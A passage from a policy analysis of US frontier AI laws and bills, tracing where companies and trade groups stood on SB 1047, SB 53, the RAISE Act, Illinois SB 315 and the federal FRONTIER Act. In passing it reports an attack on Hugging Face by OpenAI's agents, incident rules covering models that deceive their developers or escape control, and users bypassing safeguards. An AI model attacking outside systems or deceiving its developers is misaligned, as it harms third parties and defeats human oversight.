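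Anthropic came closer to supporting the bill. In July it signalled that it could support the bill if legislators made changes, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Among other amendments, it wanted them to remove the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have issued guidance and accredited auditors, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explains. Legislators removed the office and adopted many of Anthropic's other amendments. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain, and it did not ask him to sign.

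It still objected to the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, the state's role in setting requirements for auditors, the customer checks, the short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse. It expected these burdens to be manageable if officials were sensible.

Most of the other large companies were hostile to the bill. The Markup reports that Google told lawmakers it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites a legislative analysis that lists IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns". Meta's lobbyist later called it a hard bill "to red line and fix", which sounds more like opposition. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter. Transformer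 found that Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and the leading developers all either lobbied against the bill or belonged to a trade group that did. This included Anthropic, which had come close to supporting the bill.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill in a post on X. The post is weaker evidence of xAI's position than a letter would be, because Musk did not have to say which provisions the company could accept. The Future of Life Institute recorded no public stance by xAI on either of the two bills that followed.

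### Which provisions drew objections

Liability produced the sharpest disagreement. In a letter requesting a veto, CalChamber (2024), writing also for TechNet, CCIA and the National Venture Capital Association, compared a developer to an engine maker who must guarantee that nobody will ever put the engine in a dangerous car. The comparison overstates the duty, because the same letter quotes the bill's standard as "reasonable care", which a developer can meet even if someone later misuses its model. The coalition had a better point about uncertainty, since nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable care against a biological attack.

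Anthropic listed liability among the bill's benefits. The bill would have linked a developer's liability to the quality of its safety protocol, giving the developer a reason to write a good one. Anthropic also suggested strengthening liability for catastrophes as one way to make safety plans work. Neither Anthropic's letter nor OpenAI's asked for a limit on liability.

The most misleading objection was that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse", as stated in a letter that Y Combinator organised and more than 130 start-up founders signed. Wiener called this categorically false. The bill at that stage required developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, so the crime would have been lying to the state. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a more careful version of the argument, accepting that perjury has to be wilful but warning that executives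 would list every imaginable danger to protect themselves, which would make the certificates less informative. Legislators then amended the perjury clause, and CalChamber dismissed the change as marginal.

Meta concentrated on open models. In its June letter, it objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and to a mandate to meet standards that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. A developer cannot recall published weights or control what others build with them, so the shutdown duty and the liability rules were harder for Meta than for a company with closed models. Andreessen Horowitz added that a start-up could lose the model its product depended on if the attorney general had that model shut down.

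The investment firm objected to audits because there were no standard measures of AI safety for auditors to use. The Institute for Security and Technology later made a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint. Anthropic also worried that badly designed rules would distract auditors from the most important safety questions, but it still thought outside auditors were a good way to keep regulation adaptable.

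Several critics argued that the bill would apply to small firms. Andreessen Horowitz pointed to a clause covering models made by using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to *fine-tune*, or further train, a model the bill already covered. It wrote that at least three existing models exceeded this threshold and that the number would grow quickly. But the models it named, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, were not examples, because they had used that much computing power for their whole training rather than for fine-tuning a covered model. The firm's stronger point was that the bill set no size threshold for lightly modified copies.

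Chamber of Progress (2024) had made nearly the opposite complaint in April. It thought the bill favoured the largest models and those built on them, and would therefore discourage companies from developing new models of their own. The bill had changed by August, so both groups may have read their version correctly, but legislators could hardly have satisfied both.

Opponents said far less about SB 1047's whistleblower protections, which Meta, Microsoft and Google barely mentioned in their letters, according to The Markup. Another coalition, including Chamber of Progress, Engine and NetChoice, argued that some of the bill's mandates exceeded those of the EU's AI Act, according to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. CSIS agrees that the bill went much further than the EU's law.

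Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, mostly for reasons of his own. He objected that it regulated models by size. A small, specialised model could be just as dangerous and escape the rules, while a large one would face strict standards even for basic tasks. CalChamber had also made the first of these points. He did not mention liability, audits or the shutdown duty. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, disagreeing with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's risks to national security, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act.

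### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI. The report came out in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put many of its recommendations into law. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a summary of each new model's catastrophic risks by the time it releases the model, and provide the state with summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It can still release a model it has found to be dangerous. The law has no shutdown requirement and no rules for cloud companies.

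In July 2025 an Assembly committee added mandatory third-party audits despite objections from the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports. The audits did not last the summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published a list of what legislators had cut "to address opposition concerns", which is unusually direct evidence of what opponents minded. Legislators had:

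- removed the audits, which would have begun in 2030
- taken away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered
- made risk assessments of internally used models confidential
- ended whistleblower protection for contractors
- reduced the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million.

They also narrowed the incidents that a developer must report. Loss of control over a model now counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents hurt nobody, so it would not have counted as a loss of control, though it might have counted under a separate category for models that deceive their developers.

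Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, after legislators removed the audits. It called the bill a "trust-but-verify" approach and said it would still prefer a federal law. The committee named Anthropic as a supporter and mentioned no other frontier developer. The Future of Life Institute found no public stance by Meta.

OpenAI's account of its record is hard to reconcile with the documents of the time. In September 2026, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. But in August 2025, a month before the final votes, OpenAI (2025) had asked Newsom to include two existing arrangements in any "compliance pathway" under California law, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and an agreement to let CAISI test models. OpenAI had already committed to both, so a law that accepted them as compliance would have added little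 to its duties. On a page presenting the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a patchwork of state rules and asked readers to imagine the Space Race under state-by-state regulation of transistors.

The Future of Life Institute recorded "no public stance" by OpenAI on SB 53. The state Senate's list of supporters omits OpenAI, but it also omits Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill the day before, so OpenAI's absence proves little. OpenAI clearly approved of the law by 2026, but none of these records shows it supporting the bill while legislators were still deciding.

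In its request for a veto of SB 1047, CalChamber wrote that its coalition would "even support" a California order or bill the following year, something like the White House's voluntary commitments and perhaps building on the AI Safety Institute's new standards. SB 53 left out most of what the trade groups had complained about, including the liability rules, customer checks and shutdown duty, but CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA all opposed it unless amended. They could argue that this was consistent with the earlier statement because they had not meant a law with fines.

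Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. It called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and argued that publishing safety measures could help attackers and competitors. It also criticised a $100 million threshold for computing costs and warned of the burden on start-ups. The final bill did not contain that threshold, and it required only companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework. The committee's staff noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

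The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, and Newsom signed it later that month. The Future of Life Institute found no position from Google itself, but TechNet, which represents Google, had opposed the bill. A developer that takes no public position while a group representing it opposes a bill benefits from the opposition without having to defend it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed a weaker version that December. Early versions would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models in the state, required third-party evaluations, and protected whistleblowers. CSIS reports that the evaluations faced fierce opposition, and the final text omitted all three provisions. Legislators also replaced a threshold based on training costs with California's $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier duties.

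According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta opposed the RAISE Act through the affiliated groups Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA. An industry group with ties to Google also opposed it, arguing that it was too broad and could conflict with federal policy. The institute listed no position by OpenAI or Anthropic in the summer of 2025, when the stronger bill was still pending. Lehane later included the RAISE Act among the laws that OpenAI had supported. OpenAI may well have supported the signed version, but Lehane's statement doesn't show whether it supported the ban on deployment.

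New York's final law differs in some ways from California's. The Future of Privacy Forum found that New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for repeat violations, and that large developers must keep ownership information on file with a state agency. New York's officials can also write further rules under the law, whereas California's legislators removed a similar power from SB 53.

### Illinois's SB 315 and the California bills of 2026

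Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed in 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors, a requirement the other two states had dropped. CSIS notes that the auditors also have legal duties and can face penalties, which it fears could deter independent researchers. Unlike the draft Great American AI Act, the bill has no system for licensing auditors.

OpenAI supported SB 315, according to Lehane, and backed independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (July 2026) named audits, published safety frameworks and incident reports as the three elements that states should copy from one another. This is a real change from 2025, when OpenAI wanted California to accept what the company was already doing. But the audits would only check compliance, so developers would still decide what to promise.

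Lehane also warned states against "policy creep", writing that they should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. Kwon had made much the same argument against SB 1047, but OpenAI now accepted a core of state safety law.

Eight weeks later OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, all of which had passed the Legislature and were on their way to Newsom:

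| Bill | What it would do | Who would have new duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a way to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks | The assessing organisations |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency | Auditors |
| AB 1864 | Make sellers of synthetic DNA and makers of synthesis machines follow federal screening standards | DNA and equipment companies |
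| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Chatbot companies |

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities", but he did not say which bills he meant. The explanation fits SB 813 and AB 1864 well, since more capable models increase the need for expert assessors and for checks on DNA orders. It fits SB 1119 poorly, because that bill concerns chatbots that offer children emotional support or simulated friendship (California Assembly Committee on Judiciary, 2026), and the dangers of such chatbots do not depend on frontier capabilities. OpenAI (2026) gave Newsom a different reason in a letter of 28 August, writing that SB 1119 built on youth safety measures the company had "long supported".

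OpenAI gave up little by endorsing three of the bills, because they mainly bind others. As Lehane describes it, SB 813 would create a supply of qualified assessors without requiring developers to hire them. The bill could still matter later, because a legislature could more easily mandate independent assessment once approved assessors exist. All four endorsements came too late to affect the bills' wording, though Newsom's signature was not assured after he vetoed SB 1047.

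A better test of OpenAI's change of mind came in August, when it asked California for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Lehane later said OpenAI had wanted a company to be required to tell another organisation, promptly and in writing, if the company's model got past that organisation's security during development or testing and reached or damaged protected systems. This duty would bind OpenAI directly and cover a case like the Hugging Face attack even if nobody was hurt, but it is quite narrow because the company would have to tell only the victim.

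### Why support grew

The table compares the positions on the first three bills. A dash means that neither the Future of Life Institute nor the California Legislature's analyses record a position.

| Party | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely" outweigh costs | Endorsed | — |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance in 2025; later said it had supported it | Later said it had supported it |
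| Google | Opposed unless amended | Trade group opposed | Linked group opposed |
| Meta | "Concerns"; lobbied against | No public stance | Opposed through groups |
| xAI | Musk supported | No public stance | No public stance |
| Microsoft | Wrote to lawmakers; tied to opposing groups | — | — |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | — | — |
| Y Combinator | Opposed | — | — |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed | — |
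| TechNet | Asked for a veto | Opposed unless amended | — |
| CCIA | Asked for a veto | Opposed unless amended | Opposed |

The simplest explanation for the shift in industry positions in 2025 is that the bills got weaker. Anthropic moved from a hesitant letter to an endorsement as California dropped the release ban, the shutdown requirement, the audits and court orders before harm occurred. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and those that resembled industry practice became law. But weaker bills cannot explain why OpenAI supported SB 315, which was stricter than SB 53 on the point the industry had fought hardest in both California and New York.

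Companies also found it easier to accept duties they already carried out. SB 53's sponsors argued that its requirements were minimal compared with what large developers did voluntarily, and OpenAI told Newsom that the EU's code already covered much of what California was considering. But existing practice cannot be the whole explanation either. Anthropic pointed out in 2024 that the protocols in SB 1047 were similar to those that it, Google and OpenAI had adopted, yet Google and OpenAI both opposed the bill. Google did not endorse SB 53 a year later, despite having a safety framework. The two bills differed mainly in how much an outsider could do to a developer whose protocol was poor. A company willing to publish a safety plan may still resist a law that lets a court judge whether the plan was good enough.

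The growth in capabilities explains the events of 2026 better, and Anthropic can cite it more credibly than OpenAI can. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic predicted serious potential for misuse within one to three years and wrote that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three. In June 2026, after Mythos had shown how well a model could hack, Amodei called for mandatory tests and a power to block releases. He therefore changed his position roughly when Anthropic had said stricter rules might make sense, a prediction it made before anyone knew what the models would do. OpenAI explained its change only afterwards, when one of its own systems had already attacked another company. It is hard to tell whether better models or the embarrassment of that attack did more to change its position.

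OpenAI's plan for "reverse federalism" gave it another reason to support state laws, since it wanted Congress to adopt whatever the states agreed on. The plan explains why OpenAI praised three similar state laws and warned against adding to them, but not why it supported SB 813. That bill went beyond the common core that Lehane had set out in July and moved towards the kind of technical assessment he had wanted to leave to federal experts. He still preferred a federal requirement for those assessments, but now thought California should begin without one.

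## Positions on federal preemption and the FRONTIER Act

Most companies and trade groups in this dispute want one national law, but they disagree about what it should contain. Since 2025, the White House and members of Congress have put forward two main kinds of proposal. The first would override state AI laws and replace them with few federal duties for developers. The second would exempt developers from some state laws in exchange for federal audits and incident reports. A company that accepts only the first is asking for deregulation, while one that accepts the second may want simpler rules, stronger rules or both.

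### Preemption with few federal duties

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was the clearest version of the first bargain. The House passed it in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with no federal rules to replace them. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium.

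Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in a New York Times essay in June 2025. He called it too blunt for a technology that was changing so fast, and warned that it would leave the country with neither state rules nor national ones. He was not against preemption as such. He wanted Congress to require frontier developers to publish how they test their models, and accepted that this mild standard could then replace state laws. His opposition to the moratorium is fairly strong evidence of what Anthropic wanted, because the moratorium would have spared the company from every state testing law.

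On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Preemption was less unpopular than that margin suggests, since even Cruz voted for removal once the moratorium was clearly going to fail.

The administration then tried to get a similar result without Congress through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, which threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and called on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard". The technology industry welcomed the order and state attorneys general objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

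On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws on subjects such as fraud and child protection, their zoning powers, and control over how their own agencies use AI. The White House opposed a new federal body to regulate AI broadly, preferring existing regulators and industry-led standards. The federal protections that Lennett describes concern children, energy costs, scams and digital copies of people's voices or faces, and none would require a developer to test a frontier model for catastrophic risk.

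CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the framework on the day it came out. He said it underscored the urgency of American leadership in AI and warned that an overly restrictive approach could invite legal challenges, Broadband Breakfast reports. Republicans in Congress began turning the framework into bills. Senator Marsha Blackburn's version, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, combined preemption with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech in an attempt to win over Republicans who had resisted the moratorium.

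### The Great American AI Act draft

The second bargain reached Congress on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, the draft would bar state laws about developing models for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and hire a licensed assessor.

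The draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times the office's budget. It protected employees who report violations of federal AI law, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay.

The draft's preemption went well beyond catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office named two California laws it would affect. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of the other concerns watermarks on AI-generated content. A company could therefore have supported the draft mainly to escape rules unrelated to weapons or loss of control.

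*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that BSA and ITI supported the draft. This was probably an easy choice for BSA, because most makers of business software will never train a frontier model and would not have to pay for an audit. Other parts of the industry were less happy, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted on the day of the release that the White House had been sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies.

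Opponents on the other side thought federal preemption was too much to concede in exchange for the audits. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the labour federation AFL-CIO were among the groups that quickly questioned the preemption clause. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

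### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the frontier safety provisions over the next seven weeks and introduced them on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill shares its sponsors and much of its wording with the earlier text but differs on several points that matter to developers.

| | Draft Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
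|---|---|---|
| Who needs an independent assessment | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if there is such a risk |
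| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblowers | Protected from retaliation | No provision |
| State laws overridden | Those that specifically target the development of AI models | Those on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| When preemption ends | After three years | Never |

The FRONTIER Act overrides fewer state laws than the June draft, but it does so permanently. At a panel on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised the Act for a three-year preemption, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year limit is in the June draft, not the Act, but his argument applies more strongly to permanent preemption.

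The sponsors also changed what counts as a serious incident. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. If users had bypassed the safeguards against biological weapons questions, the developer would have had to report it even if nobody was hurt. The July bill replaces that category with two others: actual catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Both versions include loss of control without requiring an injury. Unlike California's law, they would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

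### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers, with heavier duties for those that have more revenue and spend more on AI. It counts both amounts over the previous three years and includes affiliated companies. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious incidents |
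| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a compliance audit every year; report risks from internal use, normally every three months; register its owners |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed organisation for continuing independent assessment |

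Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill covers only "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The thresholds support Franklin's claim, but they also create a gap, because a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to reach a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $8 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, with no duty to write a safety framework, however dangerous the models it used internally.

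Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. That makes sense if the main worry is that the rules will come to cover ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper. But officials could not use regulation to cover equally dangerous models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which Anthropic expects developers may learn to build.

### Audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders

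The bill separates the two kinds of outside check. A large developer's annual audit would be a compliance audit, but somewhat stronger than one based only on the developer's own promises, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

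Very large developers would also need an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, including for models that only employees use. It would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would write a report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it had responded, or planned to respond, to the recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether that was adequate. The public would get a redacted copy of the report.

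Under the bill, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves a lot to the verifier's judgment, because a developer that expects its model to cure diseases could argue that the benefits justify considerable danger. Another weakness is that the bill does not clearly require the developer to follow the verifier's recommendations, though the Under Secretary could issue regulations requiring corrective action.

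A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The bill also makes verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity should attract organisations to a business in which one mistake could otherwise ruin them, but it leaves the Under Secretary as almost the only check on a careless verifier.

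The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce block a model through emergency orders rather than through a mandatory test before release. After a preliminary finding that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary can suspend its development, release or internal use, without warning the developer if there is no time. This provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The developer can demand a hearing at which the department must justify the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Anyone who wilfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

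The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue a provisional order without first persuading a judge, and no court can review that order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. The bill Anthropic drafted in October would have required the department to persuade a judge before acting.

The threshold for an order may also be lower than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, even if the disaster itself is not close. A model that could help a terrorist at some point in the next few years might qualify. The developer in the earlier example, whose model an evaluator thought could help someone build a biological weapon, would still not be subject to an order, because it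 had used only 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Secretary could probably have stopped it if it had used four times as much.

Developers would get some protection in return. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic, which was forced to suspend models in June 2026, has an obvious interest in such a rule. But an administration that wanted to punish a company could still restrict its models by giving a different reason.

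### What Section 9(b) would override

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and assessments, or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors, and decide what their own agencies buy. State attorneys general who signed up for the scheme would receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules.

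The word "new" is unclear. A company would read it as covering any duty that a state law creates, but a state might argue that a law already in force when Congress acted imposes nothing new. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. This shows what the sponsors meant, but a court would not have to follow it. State protections for whistleblowers would probably survive, because they are not among the three areas.

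The timing is a bigger problem, because the bill does not delay preemption and states would have to stop enforcing their laws as soon as it took effect. Large developers would then have a year to publish a federal safety framework and hire their first auditor. Very large developers would have until a year after the first verifier with spare capacity got its licence. Independent assessment might not begin until a year and a half after the state laws were preempted if officials took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, and it would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence.

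### Where each party stands

Less than a week after Rep. Lori Trahan introduced the bill, her office published *What They're Saying*, a list of praise from people at nine organisations, none of which is an AI developer or industry trade group. Charlie Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it was meaningfully better than the June draft. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute also supported the bill, but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. Fathom's support was predictable because it promotes licensed private verifiers, which the bill would create.

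Americans for Responsible Innovation was more critical, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

OpenAI is the one frontier developer with a clear public position on part of the bill. On 15 September, Lehane told lawmakers at a round table in Washington that the company supported the independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports "parts of" the bill, which is well short of endorsing it. CBS News described this as the company's first backing for a federal mandate of this kind. OpenAI had already proposed outside audits and assessments in its June blueprint, but now it was supporting a provision that others had written and Congress could pass. OpenAI would almost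 certainly be in the top tier, where it would face both the compliance audit and the independent assessment, and the CBS report does not make clear whether Lehane meant both. Nor does it give the company's view of emergency orders, the part of the bill that could harm OpenAI the most.

CCIA has criticised the idea of audits without rejecting it. At the panel on 1 December, Schruers said lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure and against what standards, and suggested using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The bill already does this for the compliance audit, which would check a developer against its own framework and the federal minimum. The standards for independent assessment are much harder to define, because each verifier would propose its own tests and measures and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Fathom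 considers this flexibility a strength because methods can improve without a new law. Schruers wanted objective ways to document compliance, but such standards could confirm that a company had followed a procedure without showing whether its model was safe.

| Party | Position on the FRONTIER Act | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supports the independent audits; no endorsement of the whole bill | 15 September | CBS News |
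| CCIA | Wants one national standard; asks what an audit would measure | 1 December | Keith |
| Anthropic | Not among the quoted supporters; circulated its own bill in October | July | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Google, Microsoft, Meta | Not among the quoted supporters | July | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Not among the quoted supporters | July | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
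| NetChoice, TechNet, Engine | Not among the quoted supporters | July | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| BSA, ITI | Not among the quoted supporters; had backed the June draft | June and July | Hendrix; Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Encode, Fathom, Institute for Law & AI | Praised the bill and wanted improvements or further work | July | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Wants critical changes | July | Americans for Responsible Innovation |

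A company missing from the list of supporters did not necessarily oppose the bill, because Trahan's office collected only praise and the company may have given its views elsewhere or in private. BSA's and ITI's support for the June draft does not show that they support the July bill, because the draft offered much wider preemption. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and third-party audits, but Saxena's report does not name the developers.

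The companies' other statements better indicate which bargain each would accept. OpenAI has accepted the second, and BSA and ITI accepted it in June on terms that suited them. Anthropic rejected the moratorium and then wrote its own version of the second bargain, before Amodei shifted to supporting floor preemption in November. In 2025, TechNet and Google asked for federal law to displace state rules on frontier models while relying on voluntary standards or tests, which is close to the first bargain. Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap would have added only a short disclosure about each model. NetChoice supports preemption, and CCIA wants a national standard but has not said which duties it would accept to get one.

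### The floor proposed in November

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill. It would turn Section 9(b) into floor preemption, leaving stricter state laws in force. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

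Under the revision, a developer that had accepted federal audits to avoid state ones would get the federal audits without any guarantee that states would not require more. Trahan can offer less because she will be in the majority from January, when the current bill lapses and she will have to introduce a new one. She will still need support from some Republicans or from the president, and their main reason for accepting a safety law has been preemption. Schruers said on 1 December that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was a harmonised national approach. A federal floor would not guarantee such an approach, because states could still set stricter rules.

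Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested at the same panel that Congress match the strongest protections states have adopted. Companies would then have a common standard in practice, and courts could resolve any direct conflicts under ordinary preemption rules. Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year.

### Gottheimer's mandatory government review

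Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that voluntary tests cannot replace national security oversight and that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to take the government's place. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would give the job to the National Security Agency.

According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the agency access to a covered model, its safety tests and its release plans before first releasing the model or releasing a substantially changed version. The agency would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take another 30 days if needed. The developer would generally have to carry out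 the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

Gottheimer's review is stronger than the FRONTIER Act for a model about to be released, because the developer would have to show the model to the government and fix any problems the government found. The FRONTIER Act is stronger in other ways. Its verifiers would watch a developer continuously and examine models that it never releases, while Gottheimer's review begins when a developer is ready to release a model. MeriTalk's list of capabilities also does not include evading human control. The deadline creates the same weakness as in OpenAI's blueprint.

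The two approaches could work together, with private verifiers working inside the companies and the government running classified tests before release. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October combines them in a similar way. It calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, and for audits confirming that developers meet federal standards before they release a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could lead it once her party takes control.

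### Whether state frontier laws conflict

The main argument for preemption is that companies cannot follow many different state laws at once. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but very few of these, or of the 781 OpenAI counted, concern catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors named only three state laws as examples of what Section 9 would override.

The California, New York and Illinois laws do not conflict in the strict sense, in which obeying one law means breaking another. They share a general design, and Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft's framework duties closely tracked it. The laws differ mostly in degree. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours satisfies New York and Illinois, and is early for California unless there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only Illinois requires an outside audit, as DLA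 Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out, and no other state forbids one. A company can comply with all three laws by following the strictest rule on each point. That involves some duplicate paperwork, which the developers in question can afford, since they spend billions of dollars on AI.

Schruers gave a better example of a conflict. Some state laws require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they would need to do so. He also worried that states would define AI products differently. Both problems are real, but they concern online safety and the use of AI. The FRONTIER Act expressly lets states keep their laws protecting minors, including those on age verification, so even its original preemption clause would not resolve the age-verification conflict.

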